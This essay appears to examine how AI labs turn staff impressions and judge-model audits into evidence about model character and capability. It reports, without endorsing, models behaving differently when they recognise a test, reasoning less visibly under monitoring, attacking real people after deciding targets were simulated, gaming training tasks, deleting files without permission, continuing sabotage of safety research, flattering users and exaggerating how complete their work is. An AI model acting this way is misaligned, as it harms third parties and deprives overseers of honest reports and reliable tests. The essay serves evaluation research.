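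| Standard | What Anthropic reports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | One line for each measure | What separates a 4 from a 7 |
| Examples | None for the character measures | Clear and borderline cases |
| Agreement with people | A check by staff for important cases that its models had missed | How closely people's character scores match the judge's |
| Repeatability | A score for how consistently the audited model behaves in similar scenarios | Whether the judge gives the same transcript the same score twice |
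| Blinding | A separate test for self-recognition bias | Whether the judge knew or could guess which model it was scoring |

Readers cannot tell from the published definitions where one measure ends and another begins, though the judge may have longer instructions. Condescension includes a lecturing stance, and being a wet blanket includes a moralising tone. If a model answers a question about cake with a lecture on diet, the judge could mark it down on both, and readers might count one fault as two.

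Anthropic describes the points on a scale more fully in its card for Mythos 5.2, where a judge scores evidence from inside the model for states such as awareness of being tested. A score of 1 means the state is absent, 2 to 5 that the evidence is weak or the state is unconnected to anything the model does, and 6 or more that the state is connected to a particular choice. Anthropic then reports the share of transcripts that score at least 6. A warmth scale could work the same way, with a score of 6 or more requiring, say, that the model responded to something personal the user mentioned.

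Character drift by definition appears in very long interactions, which Anthropic lists among the audit's blind spots because the audit's coverage of them is limited. A good score for character drift may therefore mean only that few of the conversations were long enough for the model's character to change. Anthropic also warns that simulated scenarios may not unfold as real ones would, even though a few are based on real internal sessions. Another limitation it lists is that most investigations are in English, so a model that is warm in English but stiff in Japanese could score well.

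The 95% intervals on Anthropic's charts show how much an average might vary with a different set of investigations. They don't account for mistakes by the judge. Suppose a judge adds a point for warmth whenever a transcript opens with a pleasantry such as "What a lovely question!" The old model opens this way in 60% of transcripts and the new one in 20%. The new model will score 0.4 points lower on average, even if people would find the two equally warm. Running more investigations would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

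Anthropic could check for this by having readers score a few hundred of the transcripts for warmth without knowing which model wrote them. If the judge and the readers ranked the models differently, the judge would be measuring something other than warmth. Publishing those transcripts with their scores would let outsiders repeat the check. Outsiders can currently do little more than examine the documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, reviews how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting is compared with that of OpenAI and Google.

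### A judge from the same family

In the audit of Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 was an investigator, the judge, and one of the models in the comparison. It often scored its successor higher than itself, and Opus 5 higher still on some measures, which suggests that it did not simply favour itself. It could still have a subtler bias. Mythos 5 may have learned in training what a warm reply looks like, and it presumably writes its own replies that way. It would then rate its own manner as warm and mark down a model that shows warmth differently. Such a bias would matter most for the warmth and fun scores, on which Mythos 5 beat its successor.

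The same difficulty arose with Opus 4.8. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's constitution, and Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases. Anthropic took some reassurance from a test of whether a judge gives higher marks to work labelled as Claude's. This test can detect favouritism towards a name, but two models with similar training may overlook the same faults however the work is labelled. If both treat a certain kind of flattery as ordinary politeness, the judge will not penalise it in any model.

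A judge from another developer would be less likely to share these habits, though most large models learn from much of the same public text. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* raises a more serious problem: a misaligned model could in principle sabotage its own tests, because developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated them. This is a concern for tests of dangerous behaviour, but shared taste is a much more likely source of error in a score for warmth.

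### Advantages over staff impressions

Despite these faults, the audit can support comparisons between models much better than casual remarks can. An employee who finds the new model colder is usually comparing this week's conversations with a memory of different ones. The audit uses the same starting scenarios and the same judge for every model, so a judge that generally overrates warmth will overrate it for all of them.

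The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the investigator responds to what the model writes, so two conversations from the same scenario can soon diverge. But with about 4,100 investigations for each model, many of these chance differences average out. A company would struggle to get its employees to hold that many comparable conversations with one model, let alone five.

A judge model is also not influenced by colleagues or by the staff chat channel, so its errors are likely to differ from those of the staff. If employees complain that a model is cold and the judge also scores it lower for warmth, the agreement is stronger evidence than another 20 complaints would be. The Fable 5.1 card has no summary of staff feedback to compare with the scores.

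The ten measures stay on the chart whatever the result, so Anthropic has to show disappointing scores as well as good ones. An employee choosing a memorable reply to portray the model can leave out disappointing replies.

### Models that recognise a test

A judge can only score the behaviour it sees, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 96% of runs in one of the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, which leaves a judge with less to read.

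UK AISI published these findings in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The 96% shows how often the model considered the possibility. The model may often have decided that the situation was real, or behaved the same way regardless. Recognition also varies widely between tests. When the institute tested Opus 4.8, the model spontaneously mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.3% of cases in an evaluation about sabotage, and in 1.2% of cases in another evaluation. A simulated chat about a lease may arouse less suspicion than an opportunity to sabotage a colleague's work.

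Anthropic has tried to measure whether awareness of being tested affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic defines this level as one where the model lets its awareness of a test "shape a substantive choice". But, as cheema objects, Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices change, or by how much. The model might have become kinder, more cautious, or merely more explicit about its doubts.

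The size of the effect matters more for some claims than for others. Suppose that recognising a test raises a model's warmth score by half a point. The difference in recognition rates, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, would then shift the comparison in Mythos 5.2's favour by a negligible 0.04 points. But if Mythos 5.2 never suspects a test with real users, the audit would overstate its warmth with them by about 0.2 points. A comparison between a model that nearly always recognises the test and one that rarely does could be wrong by almost the full half point.

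Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside Opus 4.8 that represent being in a test. The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and more often left out important information. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that awareness of a test may make the model modestly more honest and thorough. However, suppressing one of the meaningless patterns Anthropic used as controls reduced the model's remarks about being tested roughly as much as suppressing the test patterns did, so the changes in behaviour may have come partly from disturbing the model in general.

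A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

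Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This makes sense for harmful acts, because a model could also mistake real use for a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The audit's finding that Mythos 5.1 is less warm than Mythos 5 is therefore somewhat more informative than a high score for warmth would have been. The finding would be stronger if Anthropic had shown that the two models suspected a test equally often in the scenarios that affected the score.

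### A model that summarised remarks about itself

Anthropic used Mythos Preview as a kind of coder for the Impressions section of its card, giving it access to staff Slack discussions about the model and asking it to characterise its own behaviour. According to *Section 7*, a third-party summary of that part of the card, the model described itself as more of a collaborator than an assistant, with its own opinions and little deference. It also listed less flattering habits, including dense writing and early endings.

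A model can easily read everything in several busy channels, which a person would find tedious, and Mythos Preview evidently included some criticism in its summary. But it could summarise only what people had chosen to post, so popular complaints and unreported good endings would skew its summary as they skew a count of reports.

The model was also coding observations about itself. When it described itself as a collaborator, it may have been reporting what employees wrote, drawing on what it had learned in training about how Claude should behave, or both. Anthropic's warning about the model's "overly crisp" stories applies here too, because a tidy summary can merge separate complaints. For example, the remark about endings covers both closing a conversation early and trying to have the last word. An employee annoyed by one may never have seen the other, since a model can keep trying to have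 the last word without trying to end the conversation.

Suppose the imaginary lab gives its 300 reports to ten copies of the new model, and all ten list winding down early among the model's habits. This would show that the summary is repeatable and rule out that a single copy had mentioned the habit by chance. But the ten summaries would not be independent observations, because all the copies had the same training and read the same 30 complaints.

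A model can describe itself consistently without being accurate, because an answer learned in training would recur in every interview whether or not it was true. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 repeatedly about its circumstances, and the model rated its feelings about them very consistently. The concern it expressed most often was that such answers might not be valid, since it might respond positively only because of its training.

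The lab can make a summary like this easier to check by requiring the model to list the reports behind each statement. Suppose the model cites 34 reports for early winding down, and a person who reads them finds that 26 are real complaints about it and eight are about something else, such as refusals. Since there are 30 real complaints in total, the model has missed four and misread eight other reports. The list would also show how many different employees wrote the reports, which a phrase such as "staff often find" leaves out.

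To test whether the model describes itself more favourably than it describes other models, the lab could replace the model's name throughout the reports with an invented one and ask it for a second summary. If "has opinions of its own" in the first summary becomes "argues with the user" in the second, that suggests the model favours itself. The model might still recognise itself in the quoted replies, so the lab should also give the disguised reports to a model from another developer and to a person who has used neither model.

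## Turning a repeated observation into a test

The lab's random sample showed that the new model winds down early in about 10% of sessions. It didn't show whether this is unusual, because the old model might do the same. To find out, the lab has to run a test, and it should settle most of the details before it sees any results. In the imaginary lab, the steps might go like this:

1. State the claim so that it could fail. "The new model is abrupt" can survive any result, since someone can always find an abrupt reply. "The new model winds down early in a larger share of conversations than the old one" could turn out to be false. The lab also writes down how big a difference would matter to it, say 5 percentage points.
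2. Fix the code and the comparison. The lab uses its frozen definition of early winding down, names the two snapshots, and decides how many conversations to run. With 500 per model, it would detect a real difference between 5% and 10% about 85% of the time. With 100 per model, it would miss that difference nearly three times in four.
3. Choose fresh prompts. The 30 complaints and the 300 sampled sessions helped to produce the claim, so they can't also test it. Volunteers bring 1,000 new pieces of ordinary work, in the same mix as normal internal use.
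4. Run both models under the same conditions. Software randomly gives half of each kind of work to each model, with the same system prompt, memory settings and tools.
5. Code blind. Coders read the 1,000 transcripts in random order, without the models' names.
6. Report whatever comes out, including a result that contradicts the staff.

Fixing the number of conversations in advance keeps the lab from stopping when it likes the result. If it checked after every 100 conversations per model and stopped as soon as a difference looked significant, its chance of finding a difference where none exists would rise from 5% to about 14%. Selective reporting also produces false findings, because a lab that tests many mistaken remarks and publishes only the tests that seem to confirm them will eventually publish a false result.

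Anthropic took several of these steps with the password-guessing that some of Mythos 5.1's training tasks had rewarded. It built an evaluation from environments that had not shown this problem in training, and ran its released models on it as well. Every model tried to guess login details in every task, so the problem was not unique to Mythos 5.1, but the result can't show which model is worst. More serious workarounds allow a better comparison, because Mythos 5.1 attempted them in about 20% of runs and other models could have higher or lower rates.

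### What a difference of seven points shows

Suppose the new model winds down early in 60 of its 500 conversations (12%) and the old model in 25 of its 500 (5%). The difference is 7 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88/500 + 0.05 × 0.95/500), or 1.75 points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.6 to 10.4 points.

The whole interval is above zero, so the claim passed the test. But the interval starts below the 5-point difference that the lab said would matter, so the lab can't be sure the real difference is that large. Because software assigned the work at random, the lab can largely rule out that the difference arose because the new model got more of the conversations that tend to end early.

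The result is stronger evidence for the comparison than for a claim about the model's character. Even with the new model, 88% of conversations ran their course, so an employee who expects an abrupt ending will usually be wrong. The difference may also come from only one kind of work, as in this invented breakdown.

| Kind of conversation | New model | Old model | Difference in points (95% interval) |
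|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion and advice | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 16.5 (9.8 to 23.2) |
| Code | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 8 of 200 (4%) | 0.5 (−3.5 to 4.5) |
| Writing | 6 of 100 (6%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 1 (−5.3 to 7.3) |

Nearly all of the extra early endings are in discussions. The lab could say that the new model tends to close discussions early, but calling the model "abrupt" would be too broad, because it ends conversations about code much as the old one does. The interval for writing is too wide for the lab to conclude much. If the lab thought of this breakdown only after seeing the totals, it should treat the pattern as a new claim and test it on new conversations.

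A 7-point difference spread evenly across all three kinds of work would be better evidence of a trait. But every conversation would still have used the same system prompt and involved the company's own employees, so the lab would need to repeat the test with other system prompts and other users, and perhaps in other languages.

### Reusing real sessions

Finding people to hold 1,000 new conversations takes time, but the lab can reuse the thousands of sessions it has already recorded. Anthropic did this for the Mythos Preview card, using a method called resampling. It found internal Claude Code transcripts in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without explicit permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. It cut each transcript just before the destructive act, had each model produce one new action from that point, and used a judge model to decide whether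 that action was destructive.

Mythos Preview behaved less destructively than Opus 4.6, but the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's transcripts Anthropic had started from. In an invented example, two models wind down conversations early equally often, the old one mostly when the topic is work and the new one mostly when it is health. The lab takes 50 conversations in which the new model wound down early, cuts each one off before the closing reply, and has both models write the next reply. The new model winds down again in 20 of them, and the old model in 5. If the lab had started from 50 conversations in which the old model wound down early, it would have found roughly the reverse.

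The lab's 30 complaints are all about the new model, so a test that used only those conversations would be unfair to it. Anthropic started from each model's transcripts in turn and ranked the two models in the same order both times, which makes the direction of its result more believable than the size.

Both models behaved destructively less than half the time, even at points where one of them had already done so. Anthropic took this as a sign that such acts are abnormal. We should also expect a low rate when researchers choose transcripts by how they turned out, because some will record a choice the model rarely makes.

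Anthropic also uses real sessions to start, or "seed", some investigations in its automated audit. The investigator model can take an internal session in a new direction, and in some scenarios it is told to continue sessions in which a model had behaved recklessly. Anthropic acknowledges that this creates a bias, because a new model that was equally reckless in different situations would look safer than it is. It expected any such bias to slightly favour Sonnet 4.6, because the sessions came from Opus 4.6 and early versions of Mythos Preview.

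In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic says it seeds investigations with real sessions only "sparingly", for two reasons. The audit can overfit to a single situation and fail to measure how models behave in general. Also, a transcript written by one model is unlike what a new model would have produced. The second problem could easily distort a test of how models end their replies. If the old model ended each of its first five replies with a recap, the new model might continue the pattern, and coders would mistake the copied recaps for the new model's own habit.

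Outside testers never saw Mythos Preview compromise AI safety research in ordinary scenarios. When they gave the model a history that already contained small acts of this kind, an early version actively continued them in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. This kind of test shows what a model does after something has gone wrong, but it is a poor guide to how often things go wrong.

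The lab could have a model play the user instead of using volunteers or old transcripts. However, when Anthropic had models imitate the user's messages in real coding sessions, it found that models' ability to spot such imitations was improving faster than their ability to write them. The new model may therefore realise more often than the old one that its user is simulated, which would spoil the comparison if realising this changes its behaviour. cheema calls the degree to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test "evaluation invariance". The lab could check this by comparing how often the new model winds down early with simulated users and with volunteers.

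### Two curiosities that Anthropic studied at scale

People have long amused themselves by sending a model the word "hi" over and over. In one-off trials, Claude Sonnet 3.5 replied irritably, warned that it would stop responding, and then stopped. Opus 4 offered a fun fact for each number as the messages added up, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

Anthropic first studied the response at scale with Mythos Preview and found that it followed a fairly consistent course. The model seemed confused for about seven turns and remarked on the repetition. It then settled on some form of entertainment, often a serial story with recurring characters, and developed it over 50 to 100 turns, frequently towards a climax at a round number. Eventually its replies shrank to an emoji or two, or a "hi".

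This is better evidence about Mythos Preview than a single funny transcript, but the card doesn't state how many conversations there were or what share of them went this way. Since the older models had only one-off trials, the study can't show that they would never have told such stories.

The study is also relevant to the staff remark about endings, though Anthropic doesn't make the connection. Mythos Preview kept going for dozens of turns with nothing to discuss, and it frequently invited the user to say "hi" again or tried to get a different message. A model that wound down early regardless of topic or user probably wouldn't do this. The remark may still be true of ordinary conversations.

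The 30-turn conversations between two copies of Mythos Preview come closer to a proper test, because Anthropic also ran 200 for each of several older models. It told the copies, in various wordings, that they could act freely. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty about its own experience.

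The models also ended their conversations differently. Opus 4.6's ended in exchanges of single emoji 57% of the time, and Opus 4.1's ended in strings of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji 32% of the time. Mythos Preview's most often ended in the circular talk about being unable to conclude (55%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 62%).

This is only weak support for the staff remark, because the number of turns was fixed and the copies couldn't end a conversation early. In the printed example, one copy writes that it will let the other have the last word and then sends a turtle emoji. That is closer to the other half of the remark, about trying to have the last word.

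The categories also record how the conversations ended, but the staff remark is about when they ended. How long the copies stayed on substantive subjects would be more relevant, and Anthropic looked at this but published no figures. Opus 4.6 may have run out of things to say just as early. A waving hand is among its favourite emoji, so some of its emoji exchanges may also have been goodbyes. Anthropic could test the remark more closely by giving each copy a way to leave the conversation and comparing the turns at which different models use it.

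### How users test models informally

Many people outside AI companies also judge models by trying them out, known as "vibe-testing". *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studies how people do this and tries to turn it into a repeatable procedure.

Fifty-one volunteers from social media, nearly all of them AI specialists or other technical users, answered a survey. 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Most often, they tried tasks from their own work and compared models' answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with the way they work.

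Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from sources such as YouTube, Reddit and blogs. They used two models, chosen by vibe-testing, to help pick out and label the individual tests, then checked the results by hand.

From this material, they define vibe-testing as a practice in which people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer. Someone might leave a request vague on purpose, or care more about tone than detail. The procedure imitates both kinds of adaptation. A model turns a short description of a user into a profile and rewrites standard coding problems as that user might phrase them. A judge model then compares two models' answers from the user's point of view. If only one answer passes the problem's automatic tests, it wins. Otherwise, the decision depends on qualities such as clarity and tone, weighted by how much the user cares about each.

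Itzhak and colleagues tried this with four invented users and four pairs of models. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, on 100 problems from one benchmark.

| Version of the problem | Beginner | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 91% |
| Reworded without personal details | 6% | 93% |
| Rewritten for the user | 77% | 58% |

The neutral rewording hardly changed the results, so something in the personal versions caused the large shifts. After reading the answers, Itzhak and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 tends to be concise by default, while GPT-OSS-20B explains things at length like a tutor. The judges preferred GPT-OSS-20B for a beginner until the prompt reflected what the beginner wanted. Not every pair reversed in this way. The larger of two Qwen3 models won 54% of the time for the beginner with both the original and the personal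 prompts.

The judging is the weakest part of the study. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B were themselves two of the three judges in this comparison. Across the study, the judges agreed with each other 78% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.39. Six graduate students agreed with the judges 89% of the time on the original problems, but they saw only fairly short comparisons on which at least two judges had already agreed. On the personal versions, which produced the shifts, agreement between people and judges was low and the sample was too small to be conclusive. The rewriting also changed the length, context, constraints and requested style of the prompts together, so it is hard to say what caused the shifts.

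Even so, the study gives the imaginary lab a good reason to use prompts that its employees would really write. If the lab tidied up the prompts, it might find that the old model was better even though employees would prefer the new one in their own work. The experiments provide no evidence about how conversations end, because each consisted of one question and one answer.

### What a count leaves out

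Some remarks can be turned into a count with almost no loss of meaning. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview often uses the word "wedge" and Commonwealth spellings, and a program could check both. But counting sympathetic phrases would miss most of what employees meant when they compared the model's advice to a trusted friend's.

The remark about early endings loses a moderate amount of its meaning when it is coded. The lab's code records that the model made a closing move before the user had finished, but it counts a warm "good luck" and a curt dismissal the same way. It also leaves out why the behaviour seemed odd. According to Anthropic, the model wound down even conversations in which it appeared engaged, on subjects nobody would expect to be unpleasant.

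Itzhak and colleagues also had to leave things out. Their list of qualities that people judge includes friction and loss of control, which would probably cover a complaint about early endings. For the experiments, they replaced this with a narrower quality that suited single answers about code. Their procedure could therefore rate a model as excellent for a user who would soon find it annoying.

Training a model to improve a count can also create problems that the count doesn't measure. If the lab's engineers trained the next model until coders found no early endings, they might produce one that ends every reply with another question. It would score perfectly, but employees would complain that they had trouble ending conversations. The lab could catch this by also counting conversations that the model prolongs after the user has tried to stop. It should also keep asking employees for comments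 in their own words, which may reveal problems that both counts miss, such as a model that no longer says goodbye but now answers every follow-up question in four words.

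## Weighing staff judgement in a release decision

A developer may have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has counted how often a behaviour noticed by staff occurs. It must then decide how much weight to give the impressions of people who have used the model, whether they feel that something is wrong or feel sure that nothing is. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of such decisions.

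### A model that felt "slightly off"

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

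OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The company had four main kinds of evidence before the launch:

- offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality
- safety evaluations, mostly of the harm a malicious user could do with the model
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage
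- "vibe checks", in which experienced model designers spent time talking to the model

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in its launch process. The company considered holding the update back based only on the testers' remarks, but launched it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

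The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had added a reward based on such ratings when training this update. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. If users tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, training on their ratings would make the model more agreeable and also improve its A/B results. The testers judged the model against OpenAI's published aims for its behaviour, so their doubts were more independent of the training than the ratings were.

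"Slightly off" gave OpenAI little to act on, because it could describe a cold model as well as a flattering one. Suppose a tester had instead written, "I said I would resign tomorrow, and it praised my courage without asking about my savings." A colleague could then have defined a code, "endorses a risky plan without question", and tried 100 suitable prompts on each version. If the new version did this in 25% of replies and the old one in 10%, the test would have had about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two people could probably read the 200 replies in a day.

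OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let users who opted in try a model early and comment on it directly. It made these promises a week after the failed launch, so they show what it intended then, not how it decides on releases today. It also didn't say how strong a tester's doubts would have to be to stop a launch.

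### Holding back a good model

We know about the testers' doubts because the launch went badly. They may have felt the same about other updates that turned out fine. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about AI research, points out that weird models are common during development and hard to diagnose. People can end up trying to convince themselves that a model is good or bad.

According to the newsletter, OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. If a good model had a 5% chance of failing each of 100 independent checks, it would pass all of them only about 0.6% of the time, so a company that let any single doubt stop a release would hardly release anything.

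Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers flag 8 of those 10, along with 18 of the 90 good ones, because something feels off. A flagged update then has a 31% chance of being faulty. If the developer ignores the testers, it releases all 10 faulty updates. If it abandons every flagged update, it loses 18 good ones. Checking each flagged update for two days would take 52 days in total. If the check caught 80% of the faulty updates it examined and wrongly failed 5% of the good ones, the developer would stop about six faulty updates and lose about one good one.

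Mistakes of this second kind rarely come to light, because when a developer holds back a good model, users never get to show that they would have liked it.

There is better evidence that staff can overrate a model. In the first weeks of internal use of Mythos Preview, employees claimed several times that it had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. If Anthropic had accepted these claims as first made, it might have judged the model much more dangerous than it was. Anthropic admits that following up only positive claims introduces some selection bias, since nobody looked for contributions that staff had underrated.

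### Two surveys of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds at which a model requires stronger precautions. When the company assessed Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The model did so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out this ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who said whether three months of work on the model's tools would probably make it a drop-in replacement for such a researcher.

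Of 16 participants, eleven thought it unlikely that the model could be made into a replacement within three months, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Some of those five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this, such as that the model was unlikely to manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and found that each either had an easier or different threshold in mind or was more pessimistic on reflection. The company then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could be made into a replacement in that time.

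Anthropic had good reason to follow up on these answers, and it published the original ones too. But it doesn't report following up with the other 11 people, and checking only the yeses can lower their number but not raise it. Suppose 4 of 16 employees would say yes if everyone understood the question. One of those four misreads it and says no, while two of the other 12 misread it and say yes, so the survey records five yeses. If the company questions only those five, it will correct two answers and report three. If it questions everyone, it will also find the mistaken no and report four.

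People may also change a sound answer because a colleague asks whether they really meant it. To guard against this, someone who hasn't seen the answers could ask all 16 people the same clarifying questions. If there is only time to speak to some of them, there is a case for starting with those who said no, because missing a dangerous ability is worse for safety than overestimating a harmless one.

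For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its tools. If these were five different people, the proportion of positive answers was about the same as for Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue", as they had for the previous model, but that it hadn't held one.

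Anthropic avoided questioning only one side by skipping the dialogue, but its comment invites readers to make the same correction themselves. The previous drop is a poor guide to how far these numbers would have moved, because Anthropic reported following up only the answers that could go down. Staff might also have had better reasons to answer yes this time, since the new model was considerably more capable.

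Survey results also depend on who takes part. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles, whereas earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. Participants estimated that the model raised their productivity by 152% on average, less than in the earlier surveys. Anthropic later reported that technical staff put their productivity with Mythos Preview at around four times what it would be without AI. Readers can't tell how much of the increase came from the model without knowing whether Anthropic asked the same kinds of people.

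Even if the 18 were a random sample of technical staff, one yes would be consistent with anywhere from under 1% to about 27% of all technical staff agreeing. A survey this small is better for collecting reasons than for measuring opinion. Participants in both surveys mentioned weaknesses in managing ambiguous week-long tasks and understanding the organisation's priorities, and a developer can investigate these weaknesses however many people said yes.

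### One officer's judgement

Anthropic had changed the threshold by the time it assessed Mythos Preview. To cross it, the model now had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI had to speed up progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. Even 18 yes answers to a question about entry-level staff would not have shown that the model met either condition.

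Anthropic decided that the model met neither, mainly because employees had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company describes this as a "qualitative judgment" by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. It says that the basis for the judgement is hard to show to others, and that it is less confident in this conclusion than it was for any earlier model.

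Somebody has to make the decision, and an officer who talks to many teams can notice things that no single engineer would. But when only one person judges, we can't know whether another would have reached the same conclusion. The officer also learned about the model partly from employees, so the judgement and the survey may rest on many of the same experiences. Readers shouldn't count them as two independent pieces of evidence.

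Anthropic published three of the model's failures to show the basis for the judgement. In the first, the model wrote a tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, some after asking for a fact-check. In the second, it gave two confident and contradictory explanations of how some software behaved, when a single test would have settled the question. In the third, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeating identical code, in the hope of a lucky measurement. Anthropic found these failures by searching internal reports of problems, and chose cases it considered representative and easy to share.

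The examples make the officer's view easier to understand but give little evidence that it is correct. A search of problem reports will find failures by any model, and by any researcher whose colleagues report problems. To test the judgement, Anthropic could have given a random set of real tasks to both the model and its staff, and asked people to assess the results without knowing which had done the work.

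Anthropic could also have asked a second person to read the same material and write a verdict before speaking to the officer. It has since obtained something like a second opinion on a later assessment. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw a private version of Anthropic's August report and much other unpublished data. They agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Well-informed judges can therefore agree about the level of risk and still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

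Anthropic staff's daily use of the model was again the most significant factor in the card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic collected cases in which the model fell short of skilled researchers, but this time described them only in general terms, which gives outsiders even less evidence than the three failures printed previously. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, left important claims unverified or ignored key instructions. Reckless actions were less common than before, and in the largest group of related problems, the model destroyed its own work.

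The card also reports results from CoBench, an internal test in which a model receives Anthropic's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 fell short. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly lower than Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic leaned towards the staff impression and suggested that the lower score might be a quirk of the test. Either the staff impression or the test score could be right about which model is better, but the disagreement didn't affect the decision because both models scored below 85%.

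For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic again decided that the threshold for automated research did not apply. Mowshowitz agrees with the company's decision on biological weapons and, tentatively, with the one on misalignment. He thinks such marginal assessments are ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel, though he thinks this usually leads to good decisions. He objects to the decision on automated research because METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times.

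The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times, short of the doubling that Anthropic's policy gives as an example. The same calculation with the upper estimate of 2.9 gives about 2.5 times, well above a doubling.

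The published evidence is therefore compatible with either decision. Readers can't do much to settle which was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a separate summary in the 5.2 card, METR (2026) said it was unlikely, though uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. METR made those observations in September, before it finished the longer assessment. Mowshowitz reasonably asks what result would have been high enough to trigger the biological threshold. An officer who answered that question in writing before seeing the evidence would still be exercising judgement, but others could check that judgement against the written answer.

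### Rating confidence in a staff finding

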